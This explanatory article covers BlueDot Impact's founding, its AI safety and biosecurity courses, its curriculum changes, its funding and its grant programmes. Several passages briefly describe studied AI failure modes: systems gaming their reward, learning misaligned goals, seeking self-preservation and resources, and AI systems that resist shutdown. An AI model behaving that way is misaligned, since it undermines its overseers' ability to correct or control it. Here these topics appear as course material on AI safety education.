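# BlueDot Impact: its 2022 founding announcement and the AGI Safety Fundamentals courses

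## What did the 2022 announcement say, and where did BlueDot Impact come from?

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit organisation that runs free online courses for people who want to work on AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks). Participants read set texts and discuss them in small groups. BlueDot Impact began in August 2022, when the people running a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals at a local group in Cambridge, England, set up their own organisation. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its courses.

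AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, by technical or political means. It includes AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. AI governance concerns the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. They had promoted AI safety as a pressing problem for some years before 2020, and a local group, EA Cambridge, first hosted the course. Running such a course is a form of field-building, which means enlarging or improving a field by recruiting, training and connecting people.

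### A reading group that lost its newcomers

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group, whose members read a technical paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Jamie Bernardi, later a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, ran the group for a time and repeatedly saw people turn up, fail to follow the conversation and not come back. Nobody had made clear whether they needed to know machine learning first. Experienced members also got little from the group, because they kept explaining the same basic ideas. Attendance stayed low even though many people wanted to join.

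Newcomers who looked elsewhere were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to the researchers themselves. Bernardi later explained why neither worked well. The posts were in no useful order, and beginners could not tell a seminal piece from a half-baked one, so everybody built a picture of the field from scratch. Conversations used up researchers' time on elementary questions and favoured confident people, because those afraid of looking foolish in front of an expert tended not to ask. Dewi Erwan, who ran EA Cambridge, compared the situation to a physicist urging everyone to take up quantum physics when no university teaches it.

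Some people already in the field doubted that it needed a course. They had worked through the sources alone and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi agreed that someone willing to reason through the problem from first principles would probably make a good researcher, and that there were then few places to continue learning after a course. But working out a syllabus alone takes a lot of time, and the most capable people have the most other uses for their time. Without a guide, they might also miss the field's most important ideas.

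Other critics feared that the course would publicise AGI and inspire more people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this worry was reasonable before ChatGPT. The organisers were somewhat reassured that most applicants expressed an interest in safety itself. After ChatGPT put AGI in the news, a course could add little to the attention it was already getting. Bernardi admitted that these answers did not satisfy everyone.

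### RAISE, an earlier attempt

Another project had seen the need before the Cambridge organisers did. Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) aimed to increase the supply of AI safety researchers, mainly through an online course, when the field had only about 100 of them, according to the reference page of the same name on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety. RAISE's organisers planned to produce the lessons themselves. They had finished one pilot lesson when they appealed for money in *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity*, nine months after their first meeting.

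The founder, who posts as toonalfrink, described what followed in *RAISE post-mortem* (2019). More than 80 volunteers signed up, but most did not show up consistently, and the project gradually switched to paying people. It had enough money for about one full-time post at a low wage, and never for more than two months ahead, so the founder spent nearly all their time on overhead. Moving to the EA Hotel, which houses people working on EA projects, let the team grow to about four and finish a first version fairly quickly. Then an AI safety research organisation stopped its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, turned down an application. Funders told the founder that they agreed with the vision but did not think the product was coming together. RAISE stopped in June 2019, after about two years.

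In November 2021 the founder added a note at the top of the post, saying that the Cambridge course was succeeding where RAISE had failed. The founder was surprised to conclude that money, seniority and time explained little of the difference. The Cambridge organisers were "simply using existing materials instead of creating their own", which left them free to concentrate on delivery, and the founder was perplexed that nobody around RAISE had thought of doing this.

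Richard Ngo, who designed the Cambridge curriculum, gave a more modest explanation for using existing texts. He said the format came from other EA university programmes and he had no time to write many new texts. He thought it mattered more that he had started with a specific group of people who had a problem, and then made the smallest thing that would solve it. He had been thinking of what would have helped his past self.

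The two projects also differed in ways that the founder's note omits. In *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, a forum discussion, one commenter attributed the doubts to the team's apparent lack of experience in alignment research, which the commenter thought led them to teach what was obvious instead of what was useful. Ngo was himself working on alignment, and he also had more readings to choose from. Most of the core readings in the curriculum he published in late 2021 date from 2019 or later, so RAISE could not have used them for most of its life. Reliance on existing texts explains very well how the Cambridge project could begin its first round about two months after the first conversation about it, but only partly explains why that course survived and RAISE did not.

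### The pilot and the unexpected demand

That conversation took place in November 2020, when Erwan and Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, were discussing the local reading group's problems. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that would give people a structured introduction to AI safety. As Bernardi remembers it, they wanted only an onboarding course for the group.

The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world signed up, and Ngo and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion. Erwan had chosen group leaders so that they could test the material and train to lead discussions in later rounds. Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily.

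In late May 2021 EA Cambridge opened applications to anyone, anywhere. Erwan expected about 50. In his retrospective on the round, he reported receiving 268 in one place and 258 in another, and Bernardi has since put the number at 230. The organisers accepted 168 participants, as many suitable people as their 28 discussion leaders could take.

Erwan suspected that lockdowns had made people unusually keen on online programmes. Bernardi put more weight on pent-up demand, since EA had for years told people that AI safety mattered while offering them very little to do about it, and the course was the first outlet that many of them had found. The pandemic cannot have been the whole cause, since BlueDot Impact reports 400 participants for 2022, when most lockdowns were over. Its own timeline dates its first AI safety course to that year and lists only reading groups for 2021, although EA Cambridge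 had by then run the pilot and the summer round.

### The founders

Erwan led the move from a local group to a separate organisation. The page for the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) describes him as a co-founder of BlueDot Impact and former Executive Director of EA Cambridge. He is now BlueDot Impact's chief executive.

In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for the magazine of his old Cambridge college, St John's, Bernardi (2023) recounted that he had studied physics and then worked for two years as an engineer at a start-up, writing software that recognises sounds such as breaking glass. In his spare time he worked with Oxford researchers on a learning algorithm that assumes the worst case and asks a human for help when its next action might cause harm. He applied for a grant to continue this research full-time, left the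 start-up and hoped to go on to a PhD. Then Erwan needed someone to run the AI safety course. Bernardi had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field and saw the value of a faster route. He began running the course in 2021 alongside his research, and it soon became his main work.

The same article is the best evidence for a third founder. Bernardi names Will Saunter, also a former St John's student, as a co-founder, whereas the announcement credits only "the team" that had run the earlier courses. He dates the founding to August 2022 and mentions a seed grant from an unnamed philanthropic foundation. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, had funded BlueDot Impact that June, before the founding date Bernardi gives.

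### What the founders announced

"Announcing BlueDot Impact" appeared in late 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under the first name Erwan. Some people call the post "Introducing BlueDot Impact". It is only a few paragraphs long.

The founders wanted more people to work on some of the world's most pressing problems, and to do so "in an informed way". They planned to achieve this through professional, scalable, high-quality courses. Participants would engage critically with a field's literature, meet others who shared their interest and learn what careers were open to them. There is some tension between trying to increase the number of people in certain fields and inviting participants to question whether those fields deserve their time. The founders did not discuss how they would regard someone who read the arguments carefully and decided to do something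 else.

They based their plan on the belief that many skilled people already wanted to work on important problems but needed more support before they would risk changing career. They thought more of these people would make the change if they studied a field together over a sustained period and looked at the jobs in it. The applications of summer 2021 are good evidence that many people were interested, but not that a lack of support was holding them back. A shortage of places to go next would cause the same hesitation, and a course cannot fix that by itself.

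The theory also applies only to people who already have the necessary skills, as the founders' wording implies. Bernardi later said this explicitly, explaining that teaching machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work, while the AI safety course took about five hours a week for eight weeks. An undergraduate who lacked the skills to contribute would therefore not gain them from the course.

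The founders' only stated reason for creating a new organisation was to concentrate on the courses. EA Cambridge had other programmes to run, and most of the people in the summer 2021 round lived outside the UK, so it had become odd for a city group to run the course.

They then listed five things that they had been doing in the preceding months:

- working with experts in teaching to make the discussion sessions more engaging;
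- putting course design on a more formal footing, so that participants and discussion leaders could see how it worked;
- building systems to help participants make valuable contacts;
- collecting opportunities that people could pursue after a course;
- forming a team that could run and improve the courses over the long term.

The fourth item partly addressed the shortage of next steps that Bernardi had recognised. None of the five items includes a figure or a result, and the post sets no numerical targets for people trained or careers changed. The founders also did not explain how they would judge success, although Erwan had published survey results about a year earlier from the summer 2021 round. Bernardi has since written that education is hard to evaluate, because its effects come late and people take courses in subjects that already interest them. That is a fair reason for modest claims,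 but it does not explain why a new organisation would announce no measure at all. Bernardi himself thought that a course with specific aims could track something concrete, such as how many participants completed a project that built towards a career in the field.

The founders also wrote very little about AI in the post. They did not argue that AI is dangerous, and mentioned it only in the name of AGI Safety Fundamentals, which they listed alongside Alternative Protein Fundamentals, a course on replacements for conventional animal products. At the end of November 2022, Hear This Idea listed both courses and a forthcoming third on global catastrophic biological risks. Erwan had earlier also spoken of programmes on climate change and nuclear security. In 2022 the founders had a way of teaching neglected subjects, which they had tried first with AI safety, and they concentrated on AI and biosecurity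 only later.

### The argument about the name

Four of the six comments on the post are about the name. The first commenter asked why the founders had chosen it when another biosecurity project already used it. The other project was BlueDot, a Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases. The shared name was awkward because BlueDot Impact was preparing its own biosecurity course.

Erwan replied that he did not expect significant problems. His reply also appears in *All of DE's Comments + Replies*, the log of his forum account. He and his colleagues had discussed the matter with the other BlueDot in August and September and had consulted advisers inside and outside biosecurity. He said that they always used the full name, BlueDot Impact, and that their branding looked very different. He added that the public knew the separate course websites, such as the one for AGI Safety Fundamentals,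 better than the organisation, though this might change. He had been considering names since summer 2021, and both his team and the people they surveyed overwhelmingly preferred this one.

Another reader asked whether the company had been happy, in its discussions with the founders, for them to use the name, or whether it had objected and they had gone ahead anyway. No answer appears. Another commenter, who had both BlueDots in the same professional network, was "a little annoyed". The remaining two offered congratulations.

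The confusion has lasted longer than Erwan expected. BlueDot Impact now hosts the courses on its own site at a "bluedot" address, where it says it is neither the Canadian company nor a note-taking app that also uses the name. It adds that people in AI safety sometimes call it "BlueDot".

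## How do the courses work, and how have they changed?

BlueDot Impact still runs its courses in small groups, or cohorts, each with a facilitator who leads its discussions, as EA Cambridge did in summer 2021. The organisers have since changed how they admit people, how they run the sessions and most of what they teach.

### One summer in 2021

Applicants that summer answered open questions on a form, such as what they would like to learn about AI safety. Some wrote a lot and others a single sentence. Erwan later admitted that this made admissions inconsistent, and that he had probably rejected good applicants who wrote short answers.

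The organisers ranked the people they accepted by career stage, knowledge of AI safety and experience with machine learning, the modern AI technique of training software on data. They took 15 people of similar rank at a time, added three facilitators of about the same level, and sent them all an online calendar to mark when they were free. A scheduling program then searched for three weekly times, one for each cohort of five participants. The calendar showed people in India only one hour of each day, so Erwan had to enter their availability by hand.

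In mid-July Ngo gave a talk on machine learning for those who knew little about it. For the next seven weeks, each cohort met weekly on Zoom for an hour and a half, after about two hours of reading. In practice, participants who answered the final survey spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course. Participants could also attend five talks by researchers, which drew about 30 people each, and two socials, which drew about ten. After the last discussion, they could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own.

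Five of the 28 facilitators led two cohorts each. By the organisers' rough classification, only four facilitators had a relevant doctorate or worked professionally in machine learning, and 11 had an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science. Facilitators who returned a feedback form had read about two-thirds of the core texts before the course began. The facilitators' training was a one-hour workshop in which they practised handling a difficult discussion.

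About 71% of the 168 participants came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. Some cohorts thrived, but a few dwindled to nothing. The 83 people who completed the survey rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10 and the readings 7.5, but the written exercises only 5.7. Many had skipped the exercises because their facilitators never asked about them.

### What they studied

In late 2021, Ngo published the curriculum for the following round. The first three weeks presented the case for worrying about AGI, covering in turn what AGI is and when it might arrive, how it could acquire the wrong goals, and how such a system could cause a catastrophe. The course then turned to possible solutions. Week four covered ways of training AI on human demonstrations and feedback, and week five covered ways of splitting a task that people cannot judge as a whole into parts that they can. Week six combined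 interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, with agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents. The last week of reading was about AI governance.

In the second week of the 2022 version, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, participants spent about an hour and a half on four texts that all addressed why an AGI might develop goals that conflict with ours.

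The readings began with a post by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues about AI systems that scored well on the reward their designers had set without doing what the designers wanted. Lauro Langosco and colleagues then argued in a paper that even a correct reward can produce a system with the wrong goal. Ngo explains in his notes that the reward adjusts a system's behaviour during training, but the system does not use it while carrying out a task, so it may learn to pursue something else that tended to accompany the reward. Humans likewise evolved to care about things that went along with having descendants. The next reading was a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that almost any goal would give an AGI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The last was Ngo's own paper on how these problems might arise with current training methods.

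Each participant also chose one exercise, such as explaining why the systems in Krakovna's post do not illustrate Langosco's problem. In the discussion, the cohort might consider how far humans are misaligned with evolution, or whether Bostrom had overlooked any goals that an AGI would likely adopt.

The governance course began in summer 2021, when a few cohorts replaced the last three weeks of this sequence with a short governance curriculum. Only three of the 28 facilitators specialised in the subject. For early 2022, the organisers developed a full curriculum with governance researchers and offered it as a separate track for people considering careers in policy. BlueDot Impact later ran it as a standalone course.

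### Why they met in groups

Ngo's reading list was public, but Erwan thought most people would not work through it alone. A weekly meeting gave participants a deadline, and a facilitator could clear up confusion and add context. He also thought meeting others mattered more in a neglected field, because most people interested in AI safety had nobody nearby to talk to about it. Several participants said seeing others take the subject seriously had made it feel less like science fiction.

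Some evidence suggests that deadlines have an effect. The neglected exercises of 2021 suggest that people did the work their cohort was going to discuss and left the rest. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reviewed a later round whose curriculum he had developed for BlueDot Impact. He found that rarely more than 20 people ticked off an optional text, though he noted that others may have read the texts without ticking them off. By then the exercises had become popular, because participants had to explain what they had found to someone else in their cohort.

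Bernardi has cited a completion rate of about 75% in one place and close to 80% in another, against about 20% for large open online courses. When a reader asked, he said completion meant attending all eight discussions and that he had given the figure from memory. It is probably too high by that definition, since only 71% of participants in summer 2021 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Jones recorded 74% attendance at the last taught session in March 2024, but some of those people had missed earlier sessions. His best estimate for the same point in the 2023 course is 44%.

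The comparison with open courses is loose because anyone can enrol in one without intending to finish. BlueDot Impact's participants have written an application, committed several hours a week and been selected. The selection was not very strict. The organisers accepted about two-thirds of applicants in summer 2021 and, according to BlueDot Impact, 342 out of 450 in 2022. Jones also put attendance at university tutorials at roughly 30% to 60%. That is a fairer comparison, since universities select their students too, and it suggests the March 2024 course did well but not exceptionally well.

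### What broke, and how they fixed it

Live groups take a lot of work to run. BlueDot Impact later recounted that in 2022, two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one person then spent three months full-time on logistics. This work left little time for improving the teaching, and the discussion plans consisted of a few open-ended prompts. The course cost about £440 per student.

Facilitators were the scarcest resource. The organisers offered them $1,000 for eight weeks at two or three hours a week, and still had to message acquaintances at the last minute to ask whether they or anyone they knew could lead a group. BlueDot Impact now relies on Teaching Fellows, paid facilitators who work at least half-time and lead five to ten courses each. Candidates must first lead a mock discussion. BlueDot Impact therefore needs fewer facilitators, and each gets far more practice than someone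 who leads one group in their spare time.

The organisers also knew very little about what happened during a course. They asked facilitators to report attendance on a form after each session, but facilitators usually ignored the form. At the start of 2023, according to BlueDot Impact, the curriculum was still a static web page, and staff needed five to ten minutes to move one student to another cohort. Participants now log in to each session through a system that records their attendance, and rate the readings as they finish them.

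Admissions also became faster. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes using an AI model to score more than a thousand applications for the March 2024 course against written criteria, while a person made every decision. Staff answered 86% of would-be participants within two days of the deadline, whereas earlier applicants had often waited more than two weeks. In a pilot, the model had been as accurate as human scorers, but Jones acknowledged that nobody had rigorously tested whether the system was fair to unusual candidates.

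Shrinking cohorts have been harder to fix. BlueDot Impact lets people who cannot make their usual time switch to another session, and disbands cohorts that become too small. Participants on the March 2024 course made 1,052 requests to switch, and staff handled 15% of them by hand. Switching keeps people on the course but weakens the group, and one participant complained that their cohort had only two or three regulars. Disbanding a cohort puts its remaining members among more active people, but it separates them from people they know and often changes their meeting time. On the June 2024 course, staff disbanded one cohort with little warning and without offering it the choice to continue, which Jones thought was probably a mistake.

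BlueDot Impact also tried removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Because of a software bug, some participants in good standing were told they had been removed, and Jones found no clear improvement in attendance. He thought the idea might still work without the bug.

### The two alignment courses of 2024

BlueDot Impact ran the alignment course twice in 2024, starting in March and June. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17% in 2023 to 36% in the March course and 50% in the June course. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, also reported that judges rated 56% of the June projects as high-quality, compared with 42% in March. BlueDot Impact advertised for judges for the first time in June, so a change in judges may explain some of the difference.

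In March, staff reshuffled the cohorts before the project phase, and attendance dropped from 74% to 54% as soon as the phase began. Facilitators blamed the reshuffle for breaking up the relationships that kept people coming, so BlueDot Impact kept cohorts together from June. It also gave participants templates, examples of good projects and more explicit weekly goals. Because all these changes came at once, Jones could not tell which had worked.

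Attendance in the taught part of the course fell slightly. Jones reported 67% attendance at session 8 in June, down from 71% in March, and suspected that an extra week of teaching was the cause. But his earlier review put March attendance at 54% for session 8, which was the first project session, and 74% for the last taught session. Comparing the last taught session in each course gives a fall from 74% to 67%, which still fits his explanation.

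Jones thought participants had learned the main techniques very well, but rated the course "okay, but not excellent" at motivating them and developing their skills. Many failed to grasp how catastrophic the risks might be, which he blamed mainly on the second session. They had typically gone from poor to passable at telling good research ideas from bad ones. These are one staff member's impressions, drawn from interviews, projects and conversations with facilitators, but he had little reason to exaggerate the course's weaknesses.

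### The loss of agent foundations

By then the course had dropped agent foundations, one of its original subjects. This research tries to describe mathematically how an AI system relates to the world in which it acts, and is much further from everyday machine learning than the rest of the course. It filled half of week six in late 2021, and a year later it shared week seven with governance and careers. In early 2023, governance was the default for that week and agent foundations an alternative, according to a summary of the course, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Agent foundations was still a unit of BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, but BlueDot Impact's session plans for March 2024 omit it.

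In the best-known complaint, a commenter replying to Bernardi wrote that the omission made them want to start a separate course on conceptual alignment research, but called the decision "quite a reasonable" one. They thought that slow theoretical work was less pressing if AGI might arrive soon, and that most beginners would wonder why they were studying it. A facilitator on the June 2024 course criticized it more broadly, saying that the techniques it taught did not help people see how to address the fundamental problems of alignment.

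BlueDot Impact explained its omissions in general terms, writing in December 2024 that eight part-time weeks cannot cover everything in such a fast-moving field. Lack of time only partly explains the omissions, because the June course had gained a week. Staff used the extra week to cover making models robust against attack, making them forget dangerous knowledge, and controlling models that may be misaligned. BlueDot Impact said it added the first two because they were active areas of research that participants had asked about. Agent foundations had fewer people working on it and, judging by the commenter's own account, appealed less to newcomers.

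### A plan for more courses

At the end of 2024 BlueDot Impact taught courses on alignment, governance and biosecurity. That December OpenAI announced o3, a model whose results in mathematics and coding surprised even specialists, and staff concluded that these courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. They interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety, whose preferred strategies ranged from government control of AI training to complete decentralisation.

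Faced with that disagreement, BlueDot Impact organised its 2025 plan around defence in depth, the engineering principle of stacking independent safeguards so that others hold when one fails. It proposed five layers:

- preventing the training of unacceptably dangerous models;
- detecting dangerous abilities and actions;
- constraining what dangerous models can do;
- making society able to withstand the harm they cause;
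- adapting to a world that has AGI.

The courses were to have three levels. The starter level was The Future of AI, a two-hour introduction open to anyone. The foundational level had four parallel courses: AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Technical AI Safety, and Defensive Engineering, which was for people who would build protective infrastructure. Advanced programmes would address particular problems, and BlueDot Impact left their content to the specialists it was about to hire.

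BlueDot has carried out much of this plan, but the course list it published in July 2026 does not include Defensive Engineering. Biosecurity is one of the four main courses on the list, although the plan had placed it within the fourth layer. The closest course to an advanced programme is the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, in which people who can code spend 30 hours contributing to research or engineering, with weekly advice from an expert.

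### The courses in late 2026

Four free courses with live discussion now form the core of the programme.

| Course | Hours | Formats | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | 5 days or 5 weeks | The race to AGI; drivers of AI progress; pathways to harm; strategies for the transition; how to contribute |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | 6 days or 6 weeks | Alignment and training methods; interpretability; testing models for dangerous behaviour; control; supervising systems too capable for people to check directly |
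| Frontier AI Governance | About 40 | 6 days or 6 weeks | Evidence about the most advanced models; who holds power; rival proposals; governance under rapid progress; contested questions; next steps |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 6 days or 6 weeks | Preventing engineered pandemics; detecting infections early; blocking transmission |

Most people begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, which is open to people from any profession. It is recommended preparation for *Technical AI Safety*, whose participants also need to know roughly how developers train language models. They can learn the basics on their own in a two-hour course. *Biosecurity* requires no background in biology.

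The governance course has changed most recently. In July 2026 it took 25 hours, and BlueDot Impact recommended taking AGI Strategy first. By November, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* took about 40 hours and no longer included that recommendation. Its exercises are more demanding than the open-ended prompts of 2022. According to AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, a local group's version of the curriculum, participants write a briefing for a decision-maker, make the best case for a view they reject, and test a proposal against the possibility of very fast progress. They also defend a position to the group on a current dispute, such as whether to slow frontier AI development.

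The AGI Strategy course has also changed quickly. In spring 2026, the fourth unit of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* was "Defence in Depth", which took participants through the layers of the 2025 plan. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* shows that by November participants were instead weighing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recent proposal for managing the arrival of AGI, against alternatives and criticisms. Defence in depth, the idea around which BlueDot Impact had designed its whole portfolio, no longer had its own unit. Most of the core readings date from 2025 or 2026. One of the few readings kept from Ngo's 2021 curriculum is Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like", which describes two ways misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe.

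Discussion groups had about five people in 2021 and, according to BlueDot Impact, five to eight in 2024. They now have around eight, and discussions last two hours. The intensive format follows week-long courses such as BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, which ran from Monday to Friday in early 2025. It suits people who can clear a week but can't keep a regular evening free for a month or more, and BlueDot Impact tells applicants that both formats "end in the same place". Participants in 2021 advised later cohorts to finish the readings a few days before each discussion so that they had time to think. The intensive course leaves less time for this because its discussions are on consecutive days.

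## How did BlueDot Impact grow beyond running courses?

In late 2025 BlueDot Impact had five employees and mainly ran courses. A year later it had 20, only seven of whom worked on the courses. Nine worked on grants, in-person programmes and what it calls "talent investing". It plans to employ 50 people within the next 12 months.

### From 400 participants to 10,000

BlueDot Impact's published history gives 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 for 2026. It has no figure for 2025, when BlueDot Impact began running courses monthly. The 2026 figure is a running total, and the 2024 figure probably is too. If 3,500 people had taken courses in 2024 alone, the total would have reached 4,800 by that December, but BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2* put it at only "over 5,000" in autumn 2025. BlueDot Impact's *Software Engineer*, a job advert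 from about mid-2024, mentions 2,500 people over two years, which also fits a running total.

Growth may have been fastest in 2026. Around the start of the year, 6,000 people had taken a course, according to BlueDot Impact's job advert *Head of Operations*. By that spring the total was 7,000, according to its profile on a careers site. About 3,000 more people seem to have taken a course between then and November. Advertising may have helped, since a new head of growth spent more than $100,000 on YouTube sponsorships within weeks of joining.

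BlueDot Impact seems to use "trained" to mean that someone took a course. It does not say whether they had to finish, and it also calls the same 10,000 people alumni. Given the attendance Jones recorded, the number who completed a course could be well below 10,000. It is also unclear whether the total includes people who took only the two-hour introduction.

BlueDot Impact moved to London in 2023 and announced an expansion to San Francisco in 2025. By late 2026 San Francisco had become its headquarters, though it still has many staff in London.

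### Where the money came from

Nearly everything BlueDot Impact had raised by late 2025 came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation started by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have published five grants to BlueDot Impact. All were for general support, so BlueDot Impact could decide how to spend them.

The size of the August 2024 grant changed after the award. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)* (2024) gives the original amount as £3,867,018, or about $5.0 million. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) lists about half that and notes that the amount changed in February 2025, but gives no reason. BlueDot Impact's history still lists "Raised $5M" for 2024, which matches the original amount.

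| Date | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | Good Ventures |
| June 2023 | £300,000 (about $389,000) | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2023 | £1,220,321 (about $1.5 million) | Good Ventures |
| August 2024 | $2,468,511 over two years | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | $25,649,888 over three years | Good Ventures |

These grants add up to about $32.1 million, or $34.6 million with the 2024 grant at its original size. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* reported in late 2025 that the organization had raised $34 million since 2022, so almost none of that money could have come from another large donor.

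BlueDot Impact now reports $71 million and does not name the donors of the additional $37 million or so. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) may have given some of it. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of funders, mentions Coefficient's donations to BlueDot Impact but gives no amount or date, so these could just be the 2025 grant.

### From pressing problems to a workforce

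In 2022 the founders wanted to run courses on several of the world's most pressing problems. The mid-2024 job advert still used similar words but mentioned only AI safety and pandemic preparedness. Also in 2024, BlueDot Impact argued that generative AI and gene editing could cause catastrophic harm and that the world needed a more capable workforce to deal with them. Its mission is now "to build the workforce that protects humanity".

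Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants to BlueDot Impact changed in the same direction. It made the first grant as part of its work to grow the EA community. In 2023 and 2024 it described BlueDot Impact as running courses to help people increase the impact of their careers, and in 2025 as building the workforce needed to "safely navigate transformative AI".

Courses are now one of several methods BlueDot Impact uses. *About this blog* describes the organization's current strategy, "What we're building", as making sure that the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity "have capable owners". Someone can learn a lot about a problem without taking responsibility for solving it, so the number of people trained is a weak measure of this strategy's success.

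Staff have given several reasons for doing more than teaching. In late 2025, they estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the world needed 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. They did not explain how they reached the figure of 100,000. Even if all of BlueDot Impact's alumni worked full-time in the field, they would make up only about a tenth of that number.

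BlueDot Impact also argued that "training isn't enough" because there were too few ambitious organisations. After its first attempt at an incubator, described in *A BlueDot incubator v1*, it wrote that more talented people were interested in AI safety than existing organisations could absorb. Its courses produce more such people every month, so helping some of them start new organisations is a sensible response.

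By March 2026 the emphasis had shifted. BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, a plan for the career grants, identified the field's biggest bottleneck as "getting the right people to go all-in", rather than ideas or funding. But the plan's remedy was funding, so a lack of money must have been part of what kept some of these people in their old jobs, even if the field as a whole had plenty.

Biosecurity remains part of BlueDot Impact's mission partly because its staff regard biological weapons as one of the earliest and most tangible ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. BlueDot Impact's *A playbook for field strategy* describes how staff draft strategies for disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting pandemics early, then use them to decide where to send talented people and which projects to help launch.

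### How a course became a grantmaker

Rapid grants started as a way to pay for course projects. Only current participants and facilitators could apply under the original rules, which are given in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*. They could claim costs such as recruiting people for an experiment or hosting an app, but not their own time.

The idea came from an employee who noticed that people in the community needed small sums quickly and worked out how to provide them legally. Erwan tells this story in *Act in BlueDot’s best interest*, an August 2026 post about BlueDot Impact's expenses policy, which consists of those five words. Staff need no budget approval for a business expense of any size, though managers review spending afterwards. Erwan accepts that this will lead to some bad decisions and thinks the speed is worth it. He says rapid grants and career transition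 grants both began in a "scrappy" way and now have well-defined procedures.

In spring 2026, BlueDot Impact opened its rapid grants to events and community work and raised the limit to $10,000, as staff announced in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. The limit is now $20,000, and applicants can ask for living costs. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* sets out four programmes, none of which requires applicants to have taken a course.

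| Grant | What it pays for | Size | Awarded by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | A project, an event, travel or time to explore an idea | Up to $20,000 | $4.3 million in about 1,360 grants |
| Career transition | A person's full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3 million in 84 grants |
| Media | Journalists, writers and creators covering AI and biological risks | $20,000–$200,000 | $803,000 in 11 grants |
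| Seed | The first 6–12 months of a new project or organisation | $20,000–$200,000 | $1.5 million in 19 grants |

The four add up to $11.9 million, slightly less than the $12.6 million total that BlueDot Impact reports. Grants from before these programmes existed may explain some of the gap.

The average rapid grant is a little over $3,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days. Anyone can apply, but BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* says that course participants, alumni, facilitators and active members of the field are more likely to succeed.

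Career transition grants average about $63,000 and come with more conditions. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, applicants must show that they have already begun changing careers, for example through recent research or policy work, and recipients cannot keep even a part-time job. They report progress every week and return any remaining money if they find a full-time post. BlueDot Impact generally will not pay for a master's degree or a PhD, which it considers an indirect route for most people. Applicants must explain what difference the grant would make, such as letting them start sooner, but they do not have to prove that they could not make the change without it.

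The funder bulletin projected that BlueDot Impact would give about $4 million in the whole of 2026, but the money has gone out much faster. In August Erwan reported more than $1 million in rapid grants and more than $2.5 million in career transition grants, and by November BlueDot Impact had awarded $9.6 million through the two programmes. Many recipients have so far had only a few months to produce anything, so it is too early to know how many will stay in the field.

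### Help for founders

BlueDot Impact's first incubator week, in autumn 2025, began as an in-person version of the AGI Strategy course. Seven people came to the London office, and on the first day staff decided to run something closer to a start-up incubator. They hoped to find at least one pair of co-founders, but it was soon clear that none of the seven would start something together. Some participants found the change of plan disorienting. By Friday the group had written six proposals, on subjects such as data-centre security and crisis simulations.

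BlueDot Impact gave £50,000 to one start-up, Exona, which helps insurers price the risks of AI models. Exona later raised more money from others and began hiring.

Staff concluded that they should look for people who already had a co-founder, so applicants to Incubator Week now normally apply in pairs. They should already work in or near a field concerned with catastrophic risks, but they do not need an idea. Over five days in San Francisco, with all expenses paid, they study how a particular threat might develop, call experts on it, test possible responses and pitch for up to $200,000. If the pitch succeeds, the money can arrive within two weeks.

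According to BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week*, 50 people have taken part in the programme and raised more than $10 million from other funders. Their organisations work on problems such as AI systems that resist shutdown and undeclared computing power that could undermine a treaty. The fundraising total partly reflects whom BlueDot Impact invited. Fifteen founders who had each already raised at least $1 million joined the AGI Strategy course, and a handful of them went on to early incubator weeks.

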